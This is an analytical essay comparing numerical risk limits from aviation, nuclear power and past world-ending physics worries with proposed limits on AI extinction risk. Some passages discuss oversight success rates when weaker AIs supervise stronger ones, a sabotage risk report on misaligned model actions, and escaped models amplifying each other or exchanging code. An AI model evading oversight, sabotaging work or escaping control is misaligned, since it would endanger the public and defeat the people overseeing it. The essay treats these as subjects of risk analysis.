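The first two figures came from experience, but the 100 is an assumed round number. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause one fatal accident per million hours, ten times the intended rate. The limit also excludes most causes of past accidents, such as pilot error. An aircraft that meets the limit can therefore have a much higher than one-in-a-billion chance of crashing in a given hour.

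A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so flight tests alone can't show that a new design meets the limit. Engineers also calculate its failure rate from those of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has three independent control channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 hours, and can fly with any one of them. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 hours, the aircraft loses all three at least 10,000 times as often.

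The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore doesn't rely on the number alone. Its *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an official guide to the rule, tells engineers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, even if the manufacturer calculates that it almost never will. The aircraft must still be able to fly on and land after that failure.

### Why larger accidents have to be rarer

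The FAA sets stricter probability limits for failures with worse consequences. In the scale that *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* reproduces, a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers must happen less than once in 10 million flight-hours, and one that could kill many must happen less than once in a billion.

An accident at a dam or chemical plant might kill two people or two thousand, so regulators often use a continuous limit line instead of a few categories. They draw it on a graph with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people up the side, with each step on either axis a factor of ten. An analyst plots the site's estimated accidents as a falling frequency–fatality curve and checks whether it stays below the limit line. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a similar criterion for reactors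 in 1967, measuring accident size by the amount of radioactive iodine released.

A steeper line means the regulator is trying harder to avoid large accidents. British guidance from 2001 treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The table extends that single limit proportionally to other death tolls and compares it with a Dutch guideline for hazardous sites.

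| Deaths in one accident | British figure, extended in proportion | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

In the British column, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. This gives no extra weight to large accidents, because the limit multiplied by the number of deaths is the same in every row. In the Dutch column, the larger accident must be a hundred times as rare, so a death counts for more if many other people die in the same accident. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee wanted to give large accidents a much smaller extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so an accident that kills 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 separate deaths.

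One reason for the extra weight is that, besides killing people, a large accident can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town and turn the public against an entire industry. Another is that estimates for the rarest accidents are the least certain, so a regulator may want a wider margin. The objection is that each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. A regulator who spends more to prevent a death in a disaster than a death on an ordinary working day will probably save fewer people with the same money. The choice between the two columns therefore depends on what a regulator is trying to prevent besides deaths.

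The numerical goals the NRC adopted in 1986 don't include such weighting. They limit the risk to a person living near the plant, which can be the same whether a hundred people live there or a million. British planners consider population size separately. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail test that counts the people living within 30 kilometres of a proposed reactor and gives more weight to those close by, so a site can fail however safe the reactor is.

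### Conditions that made the limits usable

Regulators can compare a limit with experience because reactor-years and flight-hours accumulate. The world has about 440 reactors. If each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be one such accident about every 23 years on average. That is too few accidents to check the limit precisely, but enough to reveal a very large error. Pumps, valves and generators fail far more often than whole reactors, and engineers can use those failures to estimate how likely each step leading to a rare accident is.

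The engineers also knew most of what could go wrong, and left out some of what they couldn't estimate. In 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage from its goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, although it intended to keep that risk very low. It also never set a goal for contaminated land, even after Chernobyl showed how serious contamination could be. Staff reconsidered such a goal in 2000 but advised against it because they couldn't predict contamination well enough. Anyone who borrows the American numbers for AI would be using limits that never covered deliberate attacks, which are a large part of what people fear from AI.

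Nuclear and aviation regulators also had the authority to enforce their decisions. Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, while companies must show that their products are safe. Inspectors then check that the companies follow the rules. Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where developers have mostly regulated themselves.

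Governments choose different numbers. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists a core-damage target of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for France, Finland, Canada and Russia, ten times as strict as the American figure. All five countries can draw on much the same engineering knowledge, so the difference probably has more to do with how much safety each government wanted and thought it could afford. The NRC still had to make that choice, but its drafts, workshops and trial period let people outside the agency object before the choice became policy.

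### Limits on the risk of destroying the world

These schemes were meant for accidents that leave most people alive. Extending the British figure proportionally to eight billion deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year, and the Dutch guideline would be far stricter. On at least two occasions, though, scientists have compared the risk of destroying the world with a numerical limit.

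The first concerned the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's work in Chicago. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959. In her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of the explosion vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

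The evidence that the scientists applied this limit before the first bomb test in July 1945 is weak, although many people have since repeated the claim. Compton described the same conversation in his 1956 memoir without giving a number. In his account, he and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. In 1976, Hans Bethe, who had done some of the calculations, replied to a retelling of Buck's story that igniting the atmosphere was simply impossible and that probability was irrelevant.

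The surviving calculations fit Bethe's account better than Buck's. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. This comparison gave them a safety margin. To get a probability, they would have had to estimate the chance that they had made a mistake, and it is hard to see how anyone could have put that at three in a million. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

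Even if Compton did use the limit, it was very lax by the standards that regulators adopted later. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. He would have chosen it in secret, during a war, and partly out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first.

The second case was more public. In 1999 newspapers reported fears that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, might destroy the Earth. The most serious worry was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of themselves. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to review the danger. They concluded that established theory firmly ruled out a catastrophe.

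They also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays with comparable energies. The comparison isn't perfect, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break apart before it did any harm, whereas one made in a collider could be nearly at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, at the European laboratory CERN, considered collisions between cosmic rays in space, which could produce slow strangelets. These would eventually fall into stars and make them explode. They calculated from the number of exploding stars astronomers observe that the probability of a collider destroying the Earth was below 1 in 50 million.

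The physicist Adrian Kent replied in 2000 that this was not reassuring. With six billion people alive, a probability of 1 in 50 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment certain to kill 120 bystanders. The most cautious bound that Busza and his colleagues drew from cosmic rays allowed as many as 60,000 expected deaths. These were upper bounds, and the true probability may well have been zero, as the physicists believed. Kent objected that some of the physicists had treated the bounds alone as sufficient reassurance, without asking how low a bound would need to be.

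Kent used the rules for radiation to work out how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable in a collider experiment. To be consistent with what governments already spent on preventing radiation deaths, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 10 billion a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Counting them, or giving extra weight to large disasters, could make the limit many orders of magnitude stricter. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk well before any such experiment, after a debate that included experts with no stake in it. The Brookhaven collider had been running for three months when he circulated his paper in September 2000.

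## What numerical limits have been proposed for AI, and what are they based on?

The best-known numerical limit for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. He thinks the limit on AI's chance of causing human extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year.

### Russell's limit

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told American senators that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He called the risk from further progress towards human-level AI "unacceptable" but did not yet give a number for an acceptable level. Because "safe" was too vague to enforce, he suggested that developers at least prove that their systems would not copy themselves, break into other computers, reveal national security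 secrets or defame real people.

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reports that two years later he reasoned that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction "has got to be" 10 to 100 times lower. He gave a different reason that December, in pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he wanted confidence that the risk was no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and thought humanity would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

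Russell's figure for meltdown risk varies. Summify's *An AI Expert Warning*, an automated summary of a podcast interview, gives it as 1 in a million. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports him saying that European nuclear plants have to keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year. Regulators' targets for core damage are much looser, at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France and Finland. Russell's figure is closer to what designers calculate for the newest reactors. Westinghouse puts the risk of core damage in its AP1000 at about 1 in 2 million a year and the risk of a large release of radioactivity at less than 1 in 10 million.

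Russell's adjustment from meltdown to extinction is harder to defend than his starting figure. A meltdown may kill nobody, while extinction would kill eight billion people, so a factor of 10 to 100 is very small. If acceptable probability fell in proportion to deaths, the factor would be a million even for a meltdown that killed 8,000 people, and Russell's limit would become 1 in 10 trillion a year. Applying his own factor to the American core-damage figure would instead give a limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. His limit falls between these results because he started from a strict meltdown figure but adjusted it too little for the number of deaths.

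Russell also compares his limit with current estimates of the danger, but the two don't always cover the same period. In December 2025 he said that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Multiplying each of his two limits by the corresponding factor gives an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, or roughly 10% over a century. In New Delhi he said "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", which is the result of dividing a 10–50% chance of extinction, with no period given, by an annual limit of 1 in 100 million. If the 10% covers a decade, the annual risk is about 1% and the factor is one million. That is still far above his limit, so the correction doesn't change his conclusion.

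He has since asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, so extinction would have one limit and smaller disasters would have others, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In September 2026 he said that slowing AI development would not be enough, comparing it to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He would rather have a barrier across the road that a developer can pass only after demonstrating that its system is safe.

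### Tegmark's Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to campaign on such dangers, asked AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence, before building it. He named it after Arthur Compton, who reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the risk from the atomic bomb.

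In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Joshua Engels, tried to show how one might begin the calculation. They studied whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, and treated supervision as a contest between players with chess-style ratings. When the stronger AI was rated 400 points higher, a gap that would make a chess player roughly a 10 to 1 favourite, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games, including one about detecting harmful code hidden in a program. Tegmark put the chance of a highly advanced AI threatening humanity's existence at about 90%.

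These games are much simpler than supervising a real superintelligence, and the result depends on how large the gap in ability turns out to be. Still, unlike most personal estimates, the calculation has inputs that other researchers can measure and dispute. Tegmark hoped that if several companies published their results, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

The name "Compton constant" is slightly misleading because the constant is an estimate, whereas Compton's figure, if he ever used it, was a limit. Tegmark set no maximum for the constant, so a company could calculate 20%, publish the result and carry on without breaking any rule he had proposed.

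### Deriving safeguards from a limit

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer first set a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity per unit of time. The developer would then use that tolerance to determine what its model may be able to do and how good its safeguards must be. To illustrate the form a tolerance could take, the paper gives the example of a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure, a far smaller harm than extinction.

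A risk model links the tolerance to the safeguards by describing the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm. Given any two of the tolerance, the abilities and the quality of the safeguards, a developer can work out the third. Suppose the tolerance for a successful attack on a power grid is 1% a year, and experts judge that an AI model able to complete a certain set of hacking tasks would raise the probability to 4% if anyone could use it freely. The safeguards then have to prevent at least three-quarters of the attacks. If the developer can prevent only half, it must keep the AI model below that level of ability or stop development until its safeguards improve.

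Campos and colleagues think few safeguards exist against the gravest AI risks, so developers will mostly have to limit what their models can do. They recommend doing most of the analysis before the final training run, when plans are easier to change. They say regulators should ideally set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until they do, a company should consult the public, publish its own tolerance, and justify it if it differs much from the norms of other industries.

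*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an earlier post from the same organisation, SaferAI, argues that every capability threshold contains an unstated risk tolerance. It describes a typical argument in which one person says a model is too dangerous because it could lead to more than a million deaths. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and considers this acceptable, since doing nothing seems at least as risky. Further tests of the model might change the 5% estimate, but they couldn't determine whether a 5% risk is acceptable.

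Koessler and colleagues agree that a risk threshold should be set before capability thresholds, but they give it less authority. A company would use risk thresholds to help choose its capability thresholds, and would rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. If a model exceeded a risk threshold, the company might have to run another set of tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto.

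Their arguments for having a risk threshold at all are mostly about how companies behave. A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes this harder. The limit also ties risk estimates to decisions, so managers can't simply ignore them. The risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so the company can see whether it is spending far more to prevent a death from one than from the other. And a limit leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

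However, the risk is hard to estimate because there have been few past incidents and nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists' abilities and society's weak points. General-purpose AI also has so many uses that a developer can't foresee every consequence or fairly be held responsible for them all. Koessler and colleagues would restrict the limit to specified harms, perhaps those that follow directly from developing or using the model. To discourage companies from understating the risk, they suggest dividing a biological attack into stages and asking different assessors about each, so that no single assessor can manipulate the overall estimate.

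These arguments support having a limit, but they don't establish whether it should be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries have usually based limits on the risks people already accept or copied another industry's limit, and have seldom weighed costs against benefits systematically. These methods give very different limits when applied to extinction.

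### The risk to each person

Copying existing limits works reasonably well for the risk to an individual, because many regulators consider a 1 in a million chance of death per year low enough for a member of the public. It works less well for accidents that kill many people, because those limits vary widely. Across industries and countries, the probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Such an accident is intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and above 1 in a billion a year under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

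The limit for individuals can be applied to extinction with very little argument. If AI has a probability *p* of killing everyone this year, each person alive has at least a probability *p* of being killed by AI this year, because extinction would include that person's death. Therefore

annual risk to each person ≥ annual probability of extinction.

If a government limits the risk of death that a chemical plant can impose on its neighbours to 1 in a million a year, it should therefore hold AI developers to the same limit for extinction risk. Even the British upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is about a hundredth of the roughly 1% annual risk that Hubinger's estimate implies.

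This argument doesn't depend on a view about future generations or about how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones. The limit could also be stricter, because AI could kill people without killing everyone, and the risk of dying that way counts towards the same person's total. A suitable limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). They replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same in total. If a government wanted extinction to account for only a tenth of the risk that AI may impose on a person, the limit on extinction risk would be 1 in 10 million.

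Regulators apply individual risk limits even to useful things such as power stations and hospitals' radiation sources, so AI's benefits don't make such a limit irrelevant. Those benefits should still be considered explicitly, because a supporter of rapid AI development could reasonably argue that the neighbours of a chemical plant get little from it, while AI might cure their diseases.

A more serious problem is that a limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish scattered deaths from extinction. One technology might give each of eight billion people an independent 1 in a million chance of death every year, while another has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing them all at once. The first would kill about 8,000 people in a typical year, with little effect on humanity as a whole. The second would probably kill nobody for thousands of years, but it could eventually end human history.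 Both meet the individual limit exactly, so anyone who thinks the second is worse needs another basis for a number.

### The risk from nature

One basis for a limit is Russell's comparison with asteroids. Natural hazards already threaten humanity as a whole, and a new danger much smaller than these would hardly change the total risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the next century. That is about 1 in 100 million a year, the same as the upper end of Russell's range.

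Supervolcanoes are a larger natural danger than asteroids. Ord put their risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million a year. A limit for AI based on all natural dangers together would therefore be a hundred times looser than one based on asteroids alone. The long survival of our species offers a check on such figures. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that, since humans have lasted at least 200,000 years, the natural rate of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. This rules out very high natural risks but can't distinguish one in a million from one in 100 million.

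The asteroid figure also depends on what astronomers know. They have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next century. Ord estimates the chance of an impact of that size at about 1 in 1.5 million for an average century, but less than 1 in 150 million for the next one. It would be odd to require AI developers to be a hundred times safer because astronomers had found no large asteroid heading for Earth. Basing the limit on the long-run average avoids this problem, but the limit then no longer reflects the danger people currently face.

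People are born into the risk from asteroids and pay to reduce it, so they haven't accepted it in the way they accept the risk of driving. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether it could change the asteroid's path. Comparing an added danger with a natural risk can show that the danger would be relatively small, but that doesn't entitle anyone to add it.

### Growth against extinction

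Neither of these limits takes into account what people would gain by accepting the risk. The economist Charles Jones included those gains in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. Once it stops, the danger ends and people keep the standard of living they have reached.

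Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, which fits American evidence on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. With a 1% risk in the first year, the expected loss is 0.06 years' consumption and the gain is 0.10, so society should go ahead. The loss equals the gain when the annual risk is 10% divided by six, or about 1.7%, so if the risk were 2%, society should never start.

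As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives, while extinction would cost them more. At some point they should stop. How soon depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls:

| Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 | 55 times the original | 33% |
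| A quarter as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The first row assumes what economists call logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so enough growth can justify almost any gamble. The other rows assume a limit on how good more consumption can make life. Under the second row's assumption, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 1 in 7. Economists can estimate how people value modest changes in income, but nobody has evidence about people who are 55 times richer.

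Explosive growth outweighs the danger only if utility is close to logarithmic or AI greatly lengthens lives, as Thompson (2026) summarises the result in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Longer lives matter so much because their benefit and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and value each future year 1% less than the one before. If AI halved their chance of dying, their remaining lives would be worth a third more. Someone who cared only about their own life would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% in exchange.

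Those figures make far more risk look acceptable than any nuclear regulator would allow, partly because they come from a choice between taking the risk now and giving up the benefits for good. A third option is to wait. If humanity could otherwise last another million years, postponing the benefits by a year would lose about a millionth of their total value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 1 in a million. People who care mainly about those alive today will object that many people now living would die during the delay. Better economic data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whose lives count.

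Counting a very long future can also make the method hard to use. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction, although the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the danger as probable because it would be terrible. It applies less to a strict limit, because a limit is not an estimate of how probable the danger is.

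Other economists dispute the trade-off itself. In a model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, also from 2024, faster technological progress never raises the overall risk and may lower it, because it brings better safety technology sooner. Thompson objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. He argues that it might prefer to trade with people or tax them, since it could take more in the long run if they kept producing. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, can't flee to a rival AI, and the AI cares little about the future. But an AI that could make everything people make more cheaply would have little reason to keep them working. Even if Thompson is right, his argument is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk and wouldn't change the limit.

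In 2025, Jones estimated that society should spend at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the danger. This estimate depends less on guesses about wealth in the distant future. American agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. As with the British ALARP rule, people can use this approach to decide which precautions are worth buying, even without an agreed maximum risk.

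### How far apart the answers are

The table converts these results to the same unit. It includes the British and Dutch limits for accidents with many deaths, extended to eight billion deaths, although these limits were never meant to apply at that scale.

| Basis | Highest acceptable extinction risk per year |
|---|---|
| Jones's example, in the first year | About 1 in 60 |
| Common limit for individual risk | 1 in a million |
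| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 100 million |
| British limit for large accidents, extended in proportion | About 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch guideline for large accidents, extended | About 1 in 60 sextillion (6 followed by 22 zeros) |

The answers span about 21 orders of magnitude. Jones's example and the individual limit are four orders apart because Jones lets a large enough gain in consumption make up for a risk of death, whereas the individual limit stays the same whatever the benefit. The next gap, of two orders, comes from caring about humanity's survival as well as each person's, and from choosing asteroids as the comparison. Choosing supervolcanoes instead would remove the gap.

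The extended British limit is another four orders of magnitude below the figure for asteroids. It allows one site about 0.01 expected deaths a year, however many people the site serves. This may be reasonable for a chemical works, but a technology used by the whole world could meet it only by being almost perfectly safe. The Dutch guideline is eleven orders of magnitude lower still because it gives extra weight to large accidents, and extending it this far produces a number nobody could use.

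The limits at the two ends of the table are the least believable. Jones chose 10% growth and a 1% risk to illustrate a model, and the extended accident limits apply a rule far beyond its purpose. The middle rows, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million, require fewer implausible assumptions, and a person could accept the less strict ones without caring about future generations. Russell's range runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion.

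### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Since these gaps come from value judgements, it matters whose judgements they are. Nobody can consent to extinction on everyone else's behalf the way a patient can consent to their own dangerous operation. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes Russell's view that governments that let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" are neglecting their duty. Russell also believes that the chief executives would each like to stop but can't alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If so, even the people imposing the risk don't think they chose it freely.

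Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a limit of zero, since somebody will always refuse. People's interests also differ, so no single limit can match what each person would choose. An American aged 80 has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, compared with about 0.1% for one aged 20. The older person might sensibly accept a much larger risk from AI for the sake of faster medical progress, unless they also care about their grandchildren.

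In a 2025 poll of American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that position. "Proven safe" doesn't specify a probability, and asking people for an acceptable one might not help much. In the experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, seeing a few example odds changed people's estimates of AI risk by a factor of almost a million, and answers about acceptable risk could be just as unstable.

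Elected representatives could set the limit instead, after public hearings like those the American nuclear regulator held in the 1980s. Whatever limit they chose, their decision would have an authority that no company's has. But a nuclear accident mostly endangers people in or near the country that licensed the plant, whereas extinction would affect everyone. If the American government alone set the limit on extinction risk, about 96% of the people exposed to it would have had no vote.

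## How can a probability for the whole world be compared with a limit for one model?

People who call AI a million times too dangerous have usually divided a p(doom) by a limit. Take a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, the figure in the headlines about Hubinger. If the risk *r* is the same every year, humanity survives the decade with probability (1 − *r*)^10. Setting that equal to 90% gives

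*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year.

This annual risk is about 1.05 million times the looser end of Russell's range, 1 in 100 million a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives almost the same annual risk, but that shortcut fails for large probabilities. A 90% risk over ten years is about 21% a year, not 9%.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the decade, which few people who worry about AI believe. Suppose someone puts this year's risk at 1 in 10,000 and expects it to double every year as AI becomes more capable. The total risk over ten years is then 9.9%, with about half of it in the final year. The estimate is 10,000 times Russell's limit this year and about five million times the limit in the tenth year.

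Russell's limit covers extinction by any AI, so he can fairly compare it with a worldwide estimate. The comparison does not show that a particular model on sale today is a million times too dangerous.

### What a p(doom) covers and a threshold doesn't

Hubinger's 10% covers everything any developer might build in the next decade. A risk threshold usually applies to one company's decision about one model, and companies' estimates for such decisions are very narrow. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers.

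METR (2026) came to nearly the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its confidence was based partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence nobody can have about a model that doesn't exist yet. Neither estimate covers people who misuse a model, other companies' models, or Anthropic's future models.

Someone can therefore put the chance of extinction at 10% and rate today's models low-risk without contradiction, as the person in the doubling example does. But "low" is imprecise, and that person might well use it for a risk of 1 in 10,000 because they fear much larger risks later, although 1 in 10,000 is far above any limit based on asteroids.

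A p(doom) also depends on what people do about the danger, so it depends partly on the limit itself. If governments enforced a strict limit on AI risk, someone who now says 10% ought to give a lower number.

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for estimating AI risk continually, allows even a single model's risk to change with the conditions of deployment. A company might reasonably accept a model as a chatbot but reject it as the operator of a power grid.

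### Adding up many releases

Suppose each release of a new model has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the failures are independent. The probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A risk of 0.1% per release comes to about 4.9% over 50 releases. A regulator who starts with a limit for the whole world has to divide it among releases. If the limit is 1 in a million a year and developers release 20 models a year between them, an equal share for each release is 1 in 20 million.

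Equal shares are simple, but a regulator might prefer to give more of the total to a model with large benefits, which leaves less for the others. The regulator also has to plan for newcomers. If five companies with four releases each use up the whole limit and a sixth company joins with four more, the share for each release must fall from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 24 million.

The total risk is lower if it comes from a flaw the models share. Developers use similar methods, so a training technique that fails for one company may fail for all of them. Suppose each model's 0.1% risk is entirely the chance that a shared technique is unsafe, which would make every model trained with it dangerous. The risk over 50 releases is then 0.1%, the same as for one. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared flaw and half is particular to that model, the total is about 2.5%.

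A shared flaw therefore makes the total risk smaller for a given risk per release, but it makes some precautions less useful. Halving the number of releases would roughly halve the total risk if each release's risk were independent, but it would not reduce the risk from a flaw that all the models have. The models may also fail at the same time, leaving no sound AI system to help contain the damage.

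The probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, however the failures are related. A regulator who divides the limit by 20 is therefore being cautious, except about catastrophes that need more than one model. Estimates that consider each model alone would leave these out. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, warn that several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

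### How every developer can add little

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Limiting it often makes sense for harms that also happen without AI. Criminals broke into computers long before language models existed, so a developer shouldn't have to answer for every break-in. Koessler and colleagues would state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea of marginal risk to models that anyone can download. A model that can only do what cheap, accessible tools already do adds very little risk.

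But the total risk can be enormous even when each marginal risk is small. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* imagines that each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. The first to build one decides humanity's fate, and has only a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough.

| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer |
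|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

With three developers, each can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points to the risk, because the risk would still be 86.4% if that developer alone dropped out. Their three contributions add up to 8.64 points. The other 80 or so points are not counted in any developer's contribution, although the risk would be zero if all three stopped.

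Marginal contributions are this small only because somebody else would probably cause the disaster anyway. When risks are small and independent, the total risk is almost their sum. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second model adds almost its full 1%. A company's model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe adds nearly ten points when the risk from others is small, but only one point when others already have a 90% chance of causing one. The greater the risk from others, the more easily a company can excuse its own model by saying it adds very little.

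Courts have heard this excuse before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine, but some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

A developer's claim that its model adds little risk may also be false. A terrorist might not know that a rival's model has weaker safeguards, might find that model harder to use, or might get further by combining the two. Accidents such as harmful health advice increase with the number of people using unsafe models, whatever competitors do.

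Marginal risk is still the right quantity for a company deciding whether to stop alone. In the example, a developer that withdrew would lower the chance of doom by only 2.88 percentage points, and might do more good by staying and sharing safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. This gives one company a reason to continue, but it doesn't show that an 89% chance of doom is acceptable. A government able to restrain all three companies should consider that total risk.

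### Choosing the baseline

Whether a model passes can depend on the baseline its developer compares it with, which could be unaided people, the technology of some earlier year, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model. The abstract of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* criticises developers for being inconsistent about whether their baseline includes the most dangerous AI models already available.

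Suppose the yearly probability of a certain kind of attack is 0.1% without modern AI, each new model raises it by 0.05 percentage points, and the rule allows an increase of at most 0.1 points. If the rule measures the increase from the previous model, every release passes, even though after ten releases the probability is 0.6%, six times where it began. A developer whose next model would add too much could also split the improvement between two releases. If the rule instead measures the increase from a world without modern AI, the third release fails, because the total increase has reached 0.15 points.

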